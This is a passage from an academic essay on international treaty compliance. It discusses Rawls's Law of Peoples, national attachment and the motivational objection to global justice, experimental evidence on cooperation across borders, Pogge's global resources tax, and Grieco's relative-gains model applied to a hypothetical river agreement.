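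Nationalists also believe that their country's claims are legitimate. Rawls answers that the Law of Peoples specifies which claims are legitimate. But a citizen has to accept its rules before she can tell whether her patriotism is proper, so proper patriotism can't explain why a people first accepts them.

Rawls gave the job of strengthening weak affinity to the statesman, which he saw as an ideal rather than an office. He thought Washington and Lincoln lived up to it and Bismarck did not. He cited the saying that a politician looks to the next election and a statesman to the next generation. Statesmen judge their society's real interests without regard to their own, and don't let vindictiveness sway them, even in war. They try to repair a lack of affinity that comes from past injustice at home or hostility between social classes.

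Rawls's main example of failed statesmanship shows how national feeling can override a rule that people would accept in calmer times. He held that the fire-bombing of Japanese cities in 1945 and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were great wrongs. President Truman described the Japanese as beasts, and Japanese lives presumably counted for less than American ones in the decision. Rawls did not think that stating the principles of just war clearly would have changed the outcome by then, because bombing civilians was already an accepted practice and people who first hear of a principle in the middle of a war treat it as one more consideration to weigh against winning.

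The same would be true of the vaccine agreement. If citizens first hear the case for exporting doses when hospitals are full, they will weigh it against the lives of people they know. They would need to have understood and accepted the terms years earlier. But Rawls does not explain how a statesman who would prepare them could win office or stay in it. A leader who spends money and time on a future duty to foreigners may lose the next election to someone who does not.

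### The motivational objection

Some philosophers argue that national attachment counts against whole theories of global justice. Their main target is the view that Rawls's egalitarian principles apply to all human beings. Charles Beitz defended this view in 1979 by imagining an original position in which people do not know their own nationality. Culp (2024), in *The Global Crisis and the Psychological Feasibility of Internationalism*, calls it "Globalism" and describes the objection to it, which we can set out in steps:

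1. People reliably make sacrifices only for those to whom they feel attached and whom they trust to do the same.
2. National identity creates this attachment and trust among compatriots, and nothing comparable joins all human beings.
3. We therefore cannot rely on most people to make large sacrifices for foreigners.
4. A principle of justice is valid only if people can acquire and keep the motive to follow it.
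5. Principles that require large sacrifices for foreigners are therefore not valid.

The best-known defender of the first three steps is the British political philosopher David Miller. In *On Nationality* (1995), he argued that modern people give their national identity so much ethical importance that they won't show equal concern for everyone in the world when sharing out resources. He also argues that a common nationality supports trust, giving a worker who pays for a stranger's unemployment benefit reason to think the stranger would do the same for her. This trust matters most when people could benefit from a scheme without contributing. Within a country, the state can also force free riders to pay. The world as a whole has neither a state nor a common culture, and in 2005 Miller wrote that nobody had yet shown "that a purely cosmopolitan ethics is viable".

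Applied to treaties, the objection challenges the claim that acceptance can sustain compliance when interest and enforcement fail. Only its first three steps matter here, because they predict what people will do, while the last two concern what justice requires.

### Do weak motives cancel a duty?

One cosmopolitan reply is that a moral claim can be valid even if people lack the motive to act on it. For example, a man who is so devoted to his children that he can't bring himself to repay a loan still owes the money. Philosophers disagree about whether psychological limits apply to every moral claim or only to claims about what people should do. G. A. Cohen's distinction between justice and rules of regulation supports the cosmopolitan reply, since it allows a principle to be true even if nobody will follow it. But this reply doesn't help the countries waiting for vaccine, because the doses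 won't be shipped if citizens with a duty to export them lack the motive to do so.

A more useful reply is that people's motives depend on the conditions in which they live. Culp defends this reply on behalf of "Internationalism", which is less demanding than Globalism. Internationalism holds that justice requires everyone in the world to enjoy certain minimum social and economic rights, and that each country may pursue greater equality among its own citizens. Culp asks whether people could stay motivated to support this minimum. He counts a motive as feasible if people who tried to keep it would be reasonably likely to succeed. The human rights movement of the late twentieth century shows that people can have this motive, but the recent rise of extreme nationalist parties gives reason to doubt that it lasts.

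Culp then considers an evolutionary explanation of these parties. Many biologists and anthropologists think that human morality developed between about 120,000 and 50,000 years ago among bands of hunter-gatherers. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, these bands kept members cooperating through punishment for breaking norms, shame at breaking them, and gossip about who was reliable. Bands that cooperated well raised more children. The writers Culp calls "Evoconservatives" infer that morality still suits cooperation within a limited group, and that a morality embracing all humanity will eventually provoke a backlash.

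Culp argues against them using an account by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who accept that early moralities often treated outsiders as unreliable partners but argue that the human moral mind is flexible. People tend to restrict their morality to insiders when groups compete for the means of survival, but can extend it to foreigners when they have enough to live on and feel safe. Buchanan and Powell add that some prehistoric groups lived in easier conditions and developed long-distance trade, intermarriage and military alliances with outsiders. Culp concludes that people who already have the wider motive should work to create and preserve the conditions in which others can acquire it.

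This is a good answer to the claim that human nature makes concern for foreigners impossible. But it predicts nothing unless its defenders specify the favourable conditions in advance. Otherwise they could explain every nationalist revival afterwards by saying that people must have felt threatened. Culp leaves identifying these conditions to future research.

The account also gives reason to worry about the treaties that matter most. Culp describes recent hostility to cosmopolitanism as a "tribalistic" reflex to global crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which brought both threats and competition for scarce resources. Vaccine-sharing agreements take effect in these conditions, and many limits on weapons come under strain when countries feel threatened. If Culp is right, people may sincerely accept such terms in good years but lose the motive to keep them in a crisis, when compliance matters.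 Negotiators could respond by having countries make the sacrifice before a crisis, for example by locating part of the vaccine production in countries that would otherwise have to wait for exports.

### Three ways identification could affect compliance

National identification could weaken compliance by reducing people's concern for foreigners, reducing their trust in foreigners, or making them anxious about their own nation's standing. A citizen who wants to keep the vaccine at home may care more about her compatriots' lives, suspect that other producers are keeping their own doses, or resent taking instructions from a committee chaired by a rival. Each motive needs a different remedy. For example, reassuring her that other producers are sharing their doses won't reduce her resentment of the committee.

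Concern for foreigners makes a treaty safer, but many treaties can do without it. Suppose that one of the two countries that agreed to keep artillery out of a valley counts each unit of its neighbour's benefit as *w* units of its own. Compliance is then worth 3 + 3*w* a year instead of 3, breach still brings 5 because the neighbour gets nothing, and rivalry brings 1 + *w* instead of 1. Under permanent retaliation, the country complies when the weight *d* that it gives to next year's benefits satisfies

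*d* ≥ (2 − 3*w*)/(4 − *w*).

If *w* is 0.2, the threshold is about 0.37. If national feeling reduces *w* to zero, the threshold rises to 0.5, so a country with a *d* of 0.7 still complies. But the vaccine agreement may offer no comparable reward in later years, because the next pandemic could be decades away. A country without concern for foreigners would then have little reason to send the doses.

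A loss of trust can break a treaty even between countries that both want to keep it. In the earlier calculation, a willing country complied if it thought its neighbour was at least 50% likely to comply, but the threshold rose to 87.5% when the neighbour could use the valley to invade. If prejudice lowers the country's estimate from 90% to 85%, it will still comply with the ordinary treaty but not with the one that exposes it to invasion, even though neither country's attitude to the terms has changed. Good inspection can correct this kind of mistaken estimate.

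A government can object to terms that are materially good for it if they hurt its national standing. Rawls thought that peoples have a proper pride and sense of honour and ask for respect as equals. Every party to a treaty can have this respect at once, but a treaty can't satisfy two neighbours who both insist on being the most powerful country in their region. Terms that openly rank countries are especially provocative. Japan, for example, resented its naval ratio between the world wars. Inspection may make the problem worse, since a proud country can feel humiliated when foreigners search its bases. It may accept the search more easily if its own inspectors search the other side's bases on the same day.

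### When national identification helps

The same attachment can give people reasons to comply. Citizens who are proud of their country's honesty will feel ashamed if it cheats. In the valley example, a one-off penalty of 5/3 was enough to restore compliance after a large shift in power, and national shame could act as that penalty. Citizens must regard the treaty as their country's own promise to feel this kind of pride, but they need not have any affection for the neighbour. A politician who wants to leave the treaty can try to persuade them that foreigners or a disgraced former government imposed it.

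Identification may also lengthen a country's view of the future. An individual with no attachment to her nation has little reason to care what happens to it after her death. A patriot wants it to prosper for centuries, so she gives more weight to later benefits. In the self-enforcing version of the treaty, this higher *d* makes her support compliance even if she cares nothing for foreigners. (It has the opposite effect when a breach would bring a lasting advantage, because she values that advantage more too.)

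Compliance also costs money at home. A country that promises to cut fishing, for example, must persuade its coastal towns to accept fewer jobs and the rest of the population to support them. If Miller is right that shared nationality makes people willing to pay to help compatriots, a country with a strong shared identity should find this easier than a divided one.

### Experiments on nationality and cooperation

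*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how far people favour their compatriots, in which 18,411 people recruited online played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player received ten units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average wage in the player's country, and chose how many to give to a partner. Each unit given was doubled for the partner, who faced the same choice. Two players who both gave everything would end with 20 units each, but each could do better by keeping their own ten. Players made twelve such decisions, each with a new partner who was a compatriot, someone from another country, or someone whose nationality was not stated.

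On average, players gave about 41% of their units. They gave slightly more to compatriots than to the others, a difference of 0.22 of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. It ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, and was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. Most choices were hypothetical, but the bias was no different when some players in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money.

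Players favoured compatriots just as much in private as when they knew the researchers would publish their choices under a pseudonym, so the bias does not seem to be a way to win a good reputation at home. The bias came more from a wish to favour compatriots than from a wish to harm foreigners, although a prisoner's dilemma is not well suited to detecting a wish to harm. Players also expected compatriots to give more than foreigners, and this expectation was associated with the bias. That fits Miller's emphasis on trust, but a correlation can't show whether players gave foreigners less because they trusted them less. They may have wanted to keep the money and then justified this by expecting little from foreigners.

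Two of the results seem to bear on Rawls and Culp. People in culturally distant nations did not differ in how strongly they favoured compatriots, and people in nations with a stronger rule of law showed no less bias than others. Neither result refutes Rawls. He claimed that people feel less affinity with foreigners whose culture is further from their own, while Romano and colleagues tested whether two nations with very different cultures show different amounts of bias. He also expected affinity to grow through institutions that peoples share with each other, and the quality of a country's own courts doesn't measure those. The rule-of-law result is a bigger problem for any version of Culp's view on which good government at home is enough to widen people's concern.

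The bias varied far more among people within a nation than between nations, so researchers have also studied which individuals cooperate across borders. Nancy Buchan, Gianluca Grimalda and colleagues tested roughly 200 adults each in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Their paper *Globalization and Human Cooperation* (2009) reported that people in more globalised countries contributed more to a worldwide group.

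Participants received ten tokens worth about 50 US cents each. In the worldwide version, they could keep each token, put it in a local account or put it in a world account. The experimenters doubled the tokens in the local account and divided them equally among four local people. They tripled the tokens in the world account and divided them equally among twelve people from three countries. A participant therefore got back 1 token for each one she kept, 0.5 for each one she put in the local account and 0.25 for each one in the world account. Each participant would end up with 10 tokens if everyone kept theirs, 20 if everyone put them all in the local account and 30 if everyone put them all in the world account. Other versions offered only a local account, or a local and a national one.

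Participants also rated how attached they felt to their local community, their nation and the world. For each attachment, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, compared people with the highest and lowest possible ratings, holding constant the other two ratings and personal characteristics such as age and income. The entries below show how many more tokens, out of ten, people with the highest rating contributed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

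| Identification with | To the local account | To the national account | To the world account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local community | +0.34 | −0.57 | −0.48 |
| Nation | −1.34* | +0.22 | −0.36 |
| World | +1.34* | +1.28* | +1.77* |

People who identified strongly with their nation did not contribute significantly less to the world account, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 tokens less to 0.73 tokens more. They also did not contribute significantly more to the national account, which is surprising if national identity makes people willing to sacrifice for compatriots. People who identified with the world contributed more at every level, so their wider attachment did not come at the expense of their neighbours.

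The ratings measure the strength of a person's national attachment but not its kind. Rawls's proper patriot and an aggressive nationalist could both report that they feel very close to their country, and their opposite effects on cooperation might cancel out. Because participants rated their attachments after playing, someone who had just given six tokens to the world may also have described herself as closer to it.

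Both concern and trust seem to connect identity with cooperation. The same team's paper *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* reports that identification with the world predicted contributions to the world account even after controlling for what people expected of others. Grimalda and colleagues estimated that higher expectations accounted for about 40% of the association. However, the people who identified most with the world also overestimated how much others would give to it. A government that was similarly optimistic might trust a partner that was cheating, so agreements still need inspections even when the parties feel an affinity for each other.

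Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, recruited about 11,000 people in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States and grouped them by "global consciousness", which combines identification with humanity, openness to other cultures and willingness to learn from them. In a prisoner's dilemma for real money, people in the lowest group gave compatriots about 51% of their allocation and foreigners 45%. People in the highest group gave 59% and 56%, so they favoured compatriots by about half as much. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues rated people months before they played and again found less favouritism in the highest group, which partly addresses the worry about the order of the questions. But the ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in favouritism, so they would be little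 use for predicting any one person's behaviour.

Rawls expected cooperation to increase affinity, but none of these comparisons shows that it does. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* offers more direct evidence from an online experiment that recruited 1,401 people to play repeatedly in groups. Players' sense of identity and their cooperation influenced each other. The option of cooperating in a smaller local group reduced cooperation in the larger one, but higher returns from cooperating in the larger group restored it. This supports starting with institutions that return at least as much to their members as they contribute, although a short online game can't show whether the resulting attachment would last after the returns fell.

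### What people say they would support

Surveys suggest that concern for foreigners is more common than the motivational objection implies. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports a survey from January and February 2026 on whether rich countries should give 0.5% of their GDP as aid to governments in poor ones. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, 73.5% of respondents supported the policy. Support was 70.7% when the money would go directly to people in poor countries. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Adrien Fabre that found majority support for even larger transfers in eleven high-income countries.

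Only 59.5% of the OECD respondents said they would donate 0.5% of their own income. Some of this gap may reflect the assurance problem, because a national policy makes everyone pay while a donor might be paying alone. Some respondents may also find it easier to approve of a public expense than a private one. In either case, stated support is weak evidence of what people would accept once a government raised their taxes and an opposition party campaigned against the increase. Since 1970, the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and most have never done so.

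### From players to governments

Governments are drawn from the kind of people these experiments studied, and some governments answer to them, so voters and officials probably share the mild preference for compatriots that Romano and colleagues found almost everywhere. It is also hard to maintain that people have no motive to cooperate with foreigners, since many players in the experiments that used real money gave some of it up for people abroad whom they would never meet.

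Drawing conclusions about what a state will do is much harder. *The future of human cooperation*, a blog post about the 2009 experiment subtitled "Some minuscule evidence", raises the question of whether any experiment could settle how well humans will live together. The players risked a few dollars at most, whereas states may face an invasion or a pandemic. The players also had not agreed to anything, so keeping all ten tokens broke no promise, unlike a government's decision to keep vaccine it has agreed to share. People who give little to foreigners might still insist that their country honour a treaty it has signed, so the games may understate the motive to comply.

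A minister is also deciding how to use resources that belong to her citizens. Even if she would gladly give six of her own tokens to the world, she may think it wrong to give away her citizens' vaccine, because they elected her to look after them. Her partiality would then come from her office rather than from coldness towards foreigners. Feeling closer to foreigners would not change this, but a treaty her parliament had approved might, because keeping it would become part of her job.

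Better evidence would come from governments, but Lawford-Smith points out in *Preventing Deterioration in International Cooperation For Global Justice* that data on cooperation among most or all countries are rather limited. The games described here also provide almost no evidence about national standing. Players did not know which countries the other members of the world group came from, and their choices could not change their own country's rank. Of the effects of national identification, concern for standing is the one that better information is least likely to remove. To study it, we have to look at what governments did when a treaty could change their rank.

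## Do unevenly distributed benefits undermine compliance?

A treaty can change a country's rank even if every party gains from it, because some parties gain more than others. Suppose two countries, A and B, share a river and agree to dredge it and let each other's ships pass toll-free. A has large ports and many factories on its stretch of the river, so it gains 10 a year. B has only a few small towns on its stretch and gains 2.

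B could complain of loss if it is worse off than it would be without the agreement, for example because larger ships erode the banks and flood its farmland. If B benefits from the agreement but gains less than A, it could complain about the gap. It could also complain of unfairness if it gains less than fair terms would give it.

One of these complaints can be true when another is false. If A paid for nearly all the dredging, gains of 10 and 2 may be fair even though the gap is large. If B did all the work and both countries gained 6, there would be no gap, but B could still call the terms unfair. A country can also lose from fair terms, as when a heavy polluter has to stop poisoning its neighbour's water.

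### Which complaints Rawls recognised

Rawls took complaints of loss seriously, which is why his peoples reject utilitarian principles. If the dredging left B worse off by 1 a year and A better off by 10, B would not have to accept the loss just because the total gain was large. A people could still agree to a particular rule under which it sometimes loses, such as a duty to share vaccine, if it expected others to do the same for it.

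Rawls did not object to unequal benefits in themselves. He imagined peoples setting up a body to keep trade fair, a cooperative bank, and a Confederation of Peoples similar to the United Nations. Behind the veil of ignorance, all would agree to fair standards for a competitive market. Larger peoples would contribute more to the common organisations and receive proportionately more. Rawls called such differences "functional inequalities" and thought peoples would find them reasonable once their basic equality was secure. On this view, B has no complaint merely because A ships more goods.

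Rawls recognised complaints of unfairness. He assumed that wealthy countries would not form cartels or monopolise markets, and wrote that peoples must correct any "unjustified distributive effects" of their organisations. If one country used its control of ports to dictate shipping rates to another, the second could demand a correction.

Inequality can also make people feel inferior. Rawls thought that citizens of a poorer country would not be justified in feeling this way once every people had a liberal or decent government, because each people decides for itself how much wealth matters and can save or borrow if it wants more. But stability depends on whether people feel resentment, justified or not. Manolatos raised the same difficulty about envy within a society.

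### Why Rawls rejected a global difference principle

Charles Beitz proposed applying Rawls's difference principle globally, so that inequalities would have to benefit the world's worst off the most. He also proposed that countries share the benefits of natural resources even if they don't trade, so that a country with few resources could still support just institutions.

Rawls replied that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and its people's industriousness and capacity to cooperate. Japan had prospered with few resources, while Argentina had run into serious difficulties despite having many. He also cited Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in which governments could have prevented mass starvation by properly distributing the available food.

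Rawls's main objection to a global difference principle concerns two countries that start out equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a pastoral and leisurely life. Decades later, the first country is twice as rich. The principle would tax it for the benefit of the second country for as long as the gap remained. Rawls found this unacceptable because both peoples had chosen freely. He reached the same conclusion about two countries whose wealth diverges because women in one freely choose to have more children.

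Under Rawls's duty of assistance, well-ordered peoples must help a burdened society until it can sustain just or decent institutions and manage its own affairs. They may then stop, even if the society is still fairly poor. Rawls conceded that an egalitarian principle with a similar target might differ from this duty only in practical matters of taxation and administration.

A cut-off for assistance helps stability because compliance also depends on the countries that pay. An industrious country that had to subsidise a leisurely one forever could also complain of unfairness. It may find the burden easier to accept if it can see when the payments will end. Even so, Rawls thought assistance was among the duties that peoples were most likely to neglect, because it requires great foresight and powerful passions often oppose it.

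In both of Rawls's examples, the gap comes from choices each society made at home, but the gap between A and B comes partly from terms they negotiated. If B accepted those terms because A had threatened to divert the river, its smaller gain does not reflect a free choice like the decision to live a pastoral life. Rawls's case against permanent redistribution therefore does not show that B should accept whatever share the treaty gives it.

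### Pogge's egalitarian reply

*An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (Pogge 1994), a response to a 1993 lecture that Rawls later expanded into his book, proposed a "global resources tax". Each people would keep control of its natural resources but pay a tax on what it extracted and on pollution. The money would go to the world's poor, through their own governments if those governments spent it well. Pogge suggested raising up to 1% of world product, then about $270 billion a year. A tax of $2 on each barrel of crude oil would raise about a sixth of that and add about five cents to the price of a gallon of petroleum products.

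Rawls's representatives care only about whether their people can maintain just institutions. Pogge argued that if the representatives gave even slight weight to their people's standard of living, they would choose the tax, because a given sum matters more to a poor country than to a rich one and no representative knows which kind she represents. He also argued that large inequalities threaten just institutions, because rich governments and companies can bribe officials in poor countries or help a friendly faction take power.

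Pogge also denied that full national ownership of resources is a neutral starting point. Rich countries would do better without the tax and poor countries would do better with it, so either arrangement leaves some countries worse off than the other would. This makes complaints of loss harder to assess, because a country can lose something only relative to a baseline. Suppose A used to charge B's ships for passage and now lets them through free. A may regard this as a gift to B, but if B thinks the river always belonged to both countries, it will think A has only stopped taking money it had no right to.

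The tax would be unstable if rich countries refused to pay it. Pogge accepted that it would need sanctions but argued that these would not require a world government. If a country failed to pay, all other countries would put duties on its trade until they had recovered the debt and the cost of enforcement. Most countries' exports and imports were each worth between 10% and 50% of their domestic product, so no country would gain by giving up foreign trade to avoid a tax of around 1%.

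These sanctions could deter a few defectors, but they would not work if most rich countries defected together. Pogge therefore also relied on a moral commitment among their citizens. He cited Britain's suppression of the slave trade in the nineteenth century as evidence that states sometimes act for moral reasons. Britain made a large sacrifice for foreigners: it paid for all the enforcement, lost trade, and could not expect significant benefits. But Britain had the strongest navy and could act without trusting other countries to do their share, while a country paying a global tax would want to know that the others were paying too.

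Pogge thought that rich countries also had a long-term interest in fairer terms. They could stop using their wealth to entrench their advantage in negotiations, and in return other countries would give up the claim that every society may develop dangerous technologies for itself. The nuclear bargain and proposals to share the benefits of AI have a similar structure. Pogge expected that countries might enter such an arrangement partly out of prudence and become more morally committed to it as they worked together. This resembles Rawls's account of moral learning, although Pogge thought the terms had to be more equal.

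### How unequal gains can change later terms

In a later critique, *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Pogge argues that Rawls gave no way to tell when distributive effects are unjustified. Rawls relied on the basic structure to keep background conditions fair within a society, but Pogge objects that Rawls left the economic rules among peoples largely to negotiation.

Pogge imagines a world in which 15% of people live in countries with an average income of $30,000 and the rest in countries with an average of $1,200. The rich countries control 82% of world product and access to the most lucrative markets. They use the bargaining power this gives them to get trade rules that help them grow faster, and this growth gives them more power in the next negotiations. He cites estimates that the fifth of the world's people in the richest countries had 30 times the income of the fifth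 in the poorest countries in 1960, and 74 times in 1997. These estimates don't measure how much of the increase came from trade rules. China and India have grown much faster than rich countries since then, so a widening gap is not inevitable.

The same thing could happen on the river. Suppose A invests part of its gains in a railway, so that after twenty years it could manage without the river while B could not. When the treaty comes up for renewal, A can demand 11 of the total gain of 12. A gap that B found tolerable at first has led to terms it regards as unfair. B might prevent this by insisting at the outset on a rule for dividing the gains that would apply even if the balance of power changed.

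### Self-respect and self-sufficiency

*Defense of Rawls*, a reply to the cosmopolitan philosopher Gillian Brock, denies that Rawls was inconsistent. It argues that a people can become self-sufficient in a way that an individual cannot. Citizens' self-respect depends on equal citizenship rather than wealth, and a people's self-respect similarly depends on its political projects and on other peoples' recognition of its way of life. A global difference principle would also require global institutions that threatened self-determination, while the duty of assistance would not require such institutions.

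If this is right, redistribution could remove a complaint about money but create one about standing. A country that received permanent payments might resent the officials who checked how it spent them. The argument is weaker where peoples cannot live independently. A landlocked country needs its neighbours' ports, and no country can protect its climate alone. *On global justice* (Kamminga, 2003) argues more broadly that trade rules and international lenders shape the lives of people in vulnerable societies, who have no effective recourse against decisions made elsewhere. It adds that if we are unsure how large these effects are, we should assume that they matter, because the worst off would be harmed if we wrongly ignored them.

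A payment written into a single treaty also threatens self-determination much less than a worldwide scheme of redistribution does. For example, A could send B a fixed share of its gains from the river every year without having any say in how B spent it.

### How large a transfer B needs

In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed a formula for a state that cares about the gap. The state values an agreement at its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. The number *k* measures how much the gap matters to it. For B, the river agreement is worth

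2 − *k*(10 − 2) = 2 − 8*k*.

B accepts the agreement if it is worth at least zero to B, so *k* can be at most 0.25. If *k* is 0.5, the agreement is worth −2 to B, and B will refuse it even though its terms would make B richer.

A can change B's mind by giving it 1 of its gains. A then gains 9 and B gains 3, so the agreement is worth 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 to B, which is just enough. Each unit that A transfers raises B's gain by 1 and narrows the gap by 2. In general, B accepts a transfer *t* if

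*t* ≥ (8*k* − 2)/(1 + 2*k*).

| *k* | Smallest transfer B accepts | A's gain afterwards | B's gain afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Very large | Nearly 4 | Just over 6 | Just under 6 |

A never has to give up more than 4, however much B dislikes the gap, because a transfer of 4 leaves both with a gain of 6. If A cares only about its own gain, it should prefer an agreement with any of these transfers to no agreement.

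But a transfer just large enough to make B sign may not make it comply. With a *k* of 0.5 and a transfer of 1, B would lose nothing by its own reckoning if the agreement collapsed, so any immediate profit would tempt it to cheat. Suppose B could impose tolls worth 3 to it before A retaliated by ending the agreement. If B counts next year's benefits at 0.7 of this year's, the threshold for the repeated game implies that it will comply only if the agreement is worth at least 0.9 a year to it, so A would have to transfer 1.45 rather than 1.

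### Does B feel cheated or afraid?

Grieco's formula fits two very different countries. One thinks that gains of 10 and 2 are unfair. The other has no view about fairness but fears that A will spend its extra money on gunboats. Both may have a *k* of 0.5 and accept a transfer of 1, but they would react differently to other changes:

| Change | If B fears A's power | If B thinks the terms unfair |
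| --- | --- | --- |
| A becomes a trusted ally | B stops objecting | B still objects |
| A can't turn its gains into military power | B stops objecting | B still objects |
| A turns out to have done most of the work | B still objects | B objects less |
| B becomes the country that gains more | B is content | B may offer to share |

Researchers can look for these differences. Governments' statements are less reliable evidence, because a frightened government may find it more respectable to complain of unfairness than to admit fear. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin distinguish authentic appeals to justice from tactical ones, which negotiators use to look fair while pursuing their own interests.

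Grieco, a realist, thought the fear was general. Since any partner may become an enemy, he argued, a state may turn down a beneficial agreement if its partner would gain more. He later used this idea to explain disputes between the United States and the European Community over trade rules. But most Community members were American allies, so some of their objections may have come from a sense of unfairness or pressure by domestic industries.

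Robert Powell showed in 1991 that states may act as if they care about relative gains even if they care only about their own. In his model, a state that gains more can turn its lead into a military advantage and later attack. The other state refuses the unequal agreement if the attacker's losses in a war would be small enough to make attacking worthwhile, and accepts it otherwise. So *k*, the weight B puts on the gap between the two states' gains, may reflect B's circumstances rather than a fixed preference. If B expects to lose 0.5 through later coercion for each unit of the gap, it behaves as though *k* were 0.5. If B then builds a fort that makes an attack hopeless, *k* falls to zero and B will accept its gain of 2 without any transfer. A country that objected because it thought the terms unfair would still object after building the fort.

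The number of countries matters as well. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains restricts cooperation most when there are only two states and quickly matters less as the number grows. To see why, suppose B compares its gain with the average gain of the other countries in its region, which are A and three countries that gain nothing from the river. That average is 2.5, so B falls behind by only 0.5 and accepts if *k* is at most 4. B falls behind A but moves ahead of the other three. If it refuses, A may make a similar agreement with one of them, leaving B behind both.

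This reassurance depends on B caring equally about all its neighbours. If only A has an army that could reach B, the other three countries make no difference to B's fears. Relative gains are therefore most likely to prevent agreement between two leading rivals, especially over weapons or technologies that could give one of them a decisive advantage.

### Must a treaty leave every state better off?

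In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a climate treaty must leave every state better off by its own judgment. They call this condition "International Paretianism", after the term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that benefits someone and harms no one. They regard it mainly as a condition of feasibility, since states will not join a treaty that is against their interests. They accept that rich countries may have duties to poor ones but think a climate treaty is a bad way to fulfil them. Taken strictly, their condition could even require paying a rich country that would otherwise lose from the treaty.

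The condition rules out complaints of loss. It deals with a complaint about the gap only if the state itself cares about the gap. The original river agreement meets the condition if B cares only about its own gain, but not if B's *k* is 0.5.

The condition also allows a wide range of transfers. If B's *k* is 0.5 and A cares only about its own gain, any transfer of more than 1 and less than 10 leaves both countries better off. If A has more bargaining power, it will probably offer only slightly more than 1. B will sign, but a small shift in its interests could then lead it to break the agreement, so a treaty that has to survive such shifts must do more than meet the condition.

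A state can also do better by signing an agreement than by staying out, yet end up worse off than it was before. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that powerful states can sometimes go ahead without a weaker one, so that it can no longer keep things as they were. If A and another neighbour build a canal that takes most of B's trade, B may do better by joining them than by staying out, but worse than it did before the canal. Whether B can complain of a loss depends on whether we compare joining with staying out or with its position before the canal, and B's citizens will probably remember how things were before.

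### Experiments with unequal players

Researchers have studied unequal groups in a game that represents the effort to avoid dangerous climate change. As *When Fairness Is Not Enough* explains, each player receives some money and, in each of ten rounds, decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Players keep whatever they have left if the group reaches a target, but may lose it if the group falls short.

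In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave some players more money than others. If a group missed its target, its players faced a 50% chance of losing all their remaining money. A player with €40 left would lose €20 on average if the group failed, while one with €20 left would lose €10, so richer players gained more from success. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, but communication greatly improved their chances. In successful groups, rich players signalled early that they would contribute more, and the group tended to eliminate the inequality by the end.

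This supports offering B a transfer at the outset. But the early signals may not have caused the success, because groups with more generous players would probably have done better anyway.

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* also reports that groups reached their target less often in all three versions of the game with unequal endowments. These groups did especially badly in the first few rounds, when many contributed too much or too little in total. Players with more money usually gave more than others but a smaller share of what they had. Some of the failures therefore came from confusion about who should give how much, which a treaty can reduce by assigning each country a definite share.

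In another experiment, unequal starting resources had no effect on whether groups succeeded. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* compared 24 games in which every player started with €40 and 26 in which players started with amounts from €20 to €60. Every group reached the target. Most did so early, contributing more than the required average of €12 a round and stopping once they had secured the goal. The paper nonetheless concludes that unequal resources led to an unjust distribution of effort, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* likewise reports that poorer players contributed disproportionately. People may put up with unfair shares when the alternative is a shared disaster, but these results don't show whether they would do so for decades, or when the threat was less obvious.

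The players in these experiments started with unequal wealth and had not signed a binding agreement, so the results are better evidence of whether unequal parties can organise a common effort than of whether they would comply with an agreement that benefited them unequally.

### Equality in peace agreements

Civil war settlements provide evidence from parties with much more at stake. Druckman and Albin examined 16 peace agreements from the early 1990s. They scored how central four principles of distributive justice (equality, proportionality, compensation and need) were to each agreement's main terms. They then assessed how well the parties implemented each agreement and how durable it was over five years. They also took into account how difficult the conflict was. Earlier research had found that peace is harder to implement where a group is determined to spoil it, where fighters can live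 off valuable resources, or where a neighbouring state opposes the agreement.

Druckman and Albin found that difficult conflicts did less damage to an agreement's durability when principles of justice were central to the agreement. Equality accounted for most of this effect. In *Equality Matters* (Albin and Druckman, 2012), they found that agreements based on equality lasted longer, but those based on other principles of justice did not. They also found that fair negotiating procedures were strongly associated with equal terms. Some scholars had expected concern for justice to make agreements less durable, because parties who argue about the correct principle may lose a bargain that would have ended the fighting.

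Albin and Druckman report in *The Role of justice in negotiation* that the difficulty of the conflict had the strongest effect on durability, ahead of equality. Wagner and Druckman also studied 16 peace agreements and found that equality provisions contributed to durable peace through the stability of the agreements themselves. The provisions did not lead to economic stability, so prosperity is unlikely to explain why the parties kept the peace.

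Sixteen cases are too few to separate many possible causes. Parties that already trusted each other may have found it easier both to agree on equal terms and to keep them. In a civil war settlement, equality can also mean equal rights or an equal number of ministers for each side, which is closer to the equal standing Rawls wanted for peoples than to an equal division of economic gains. So the evidence suggests that B would be more likely to comply if it had an equal vote on the commission that manages the river, but it is less informative about whether B needs to gain as much as A. *A substantive approach to peace* (2025) still calls the question of why some settlements last a persistent puzzle, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on how the parties negotiate.

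### What citizens count as fair

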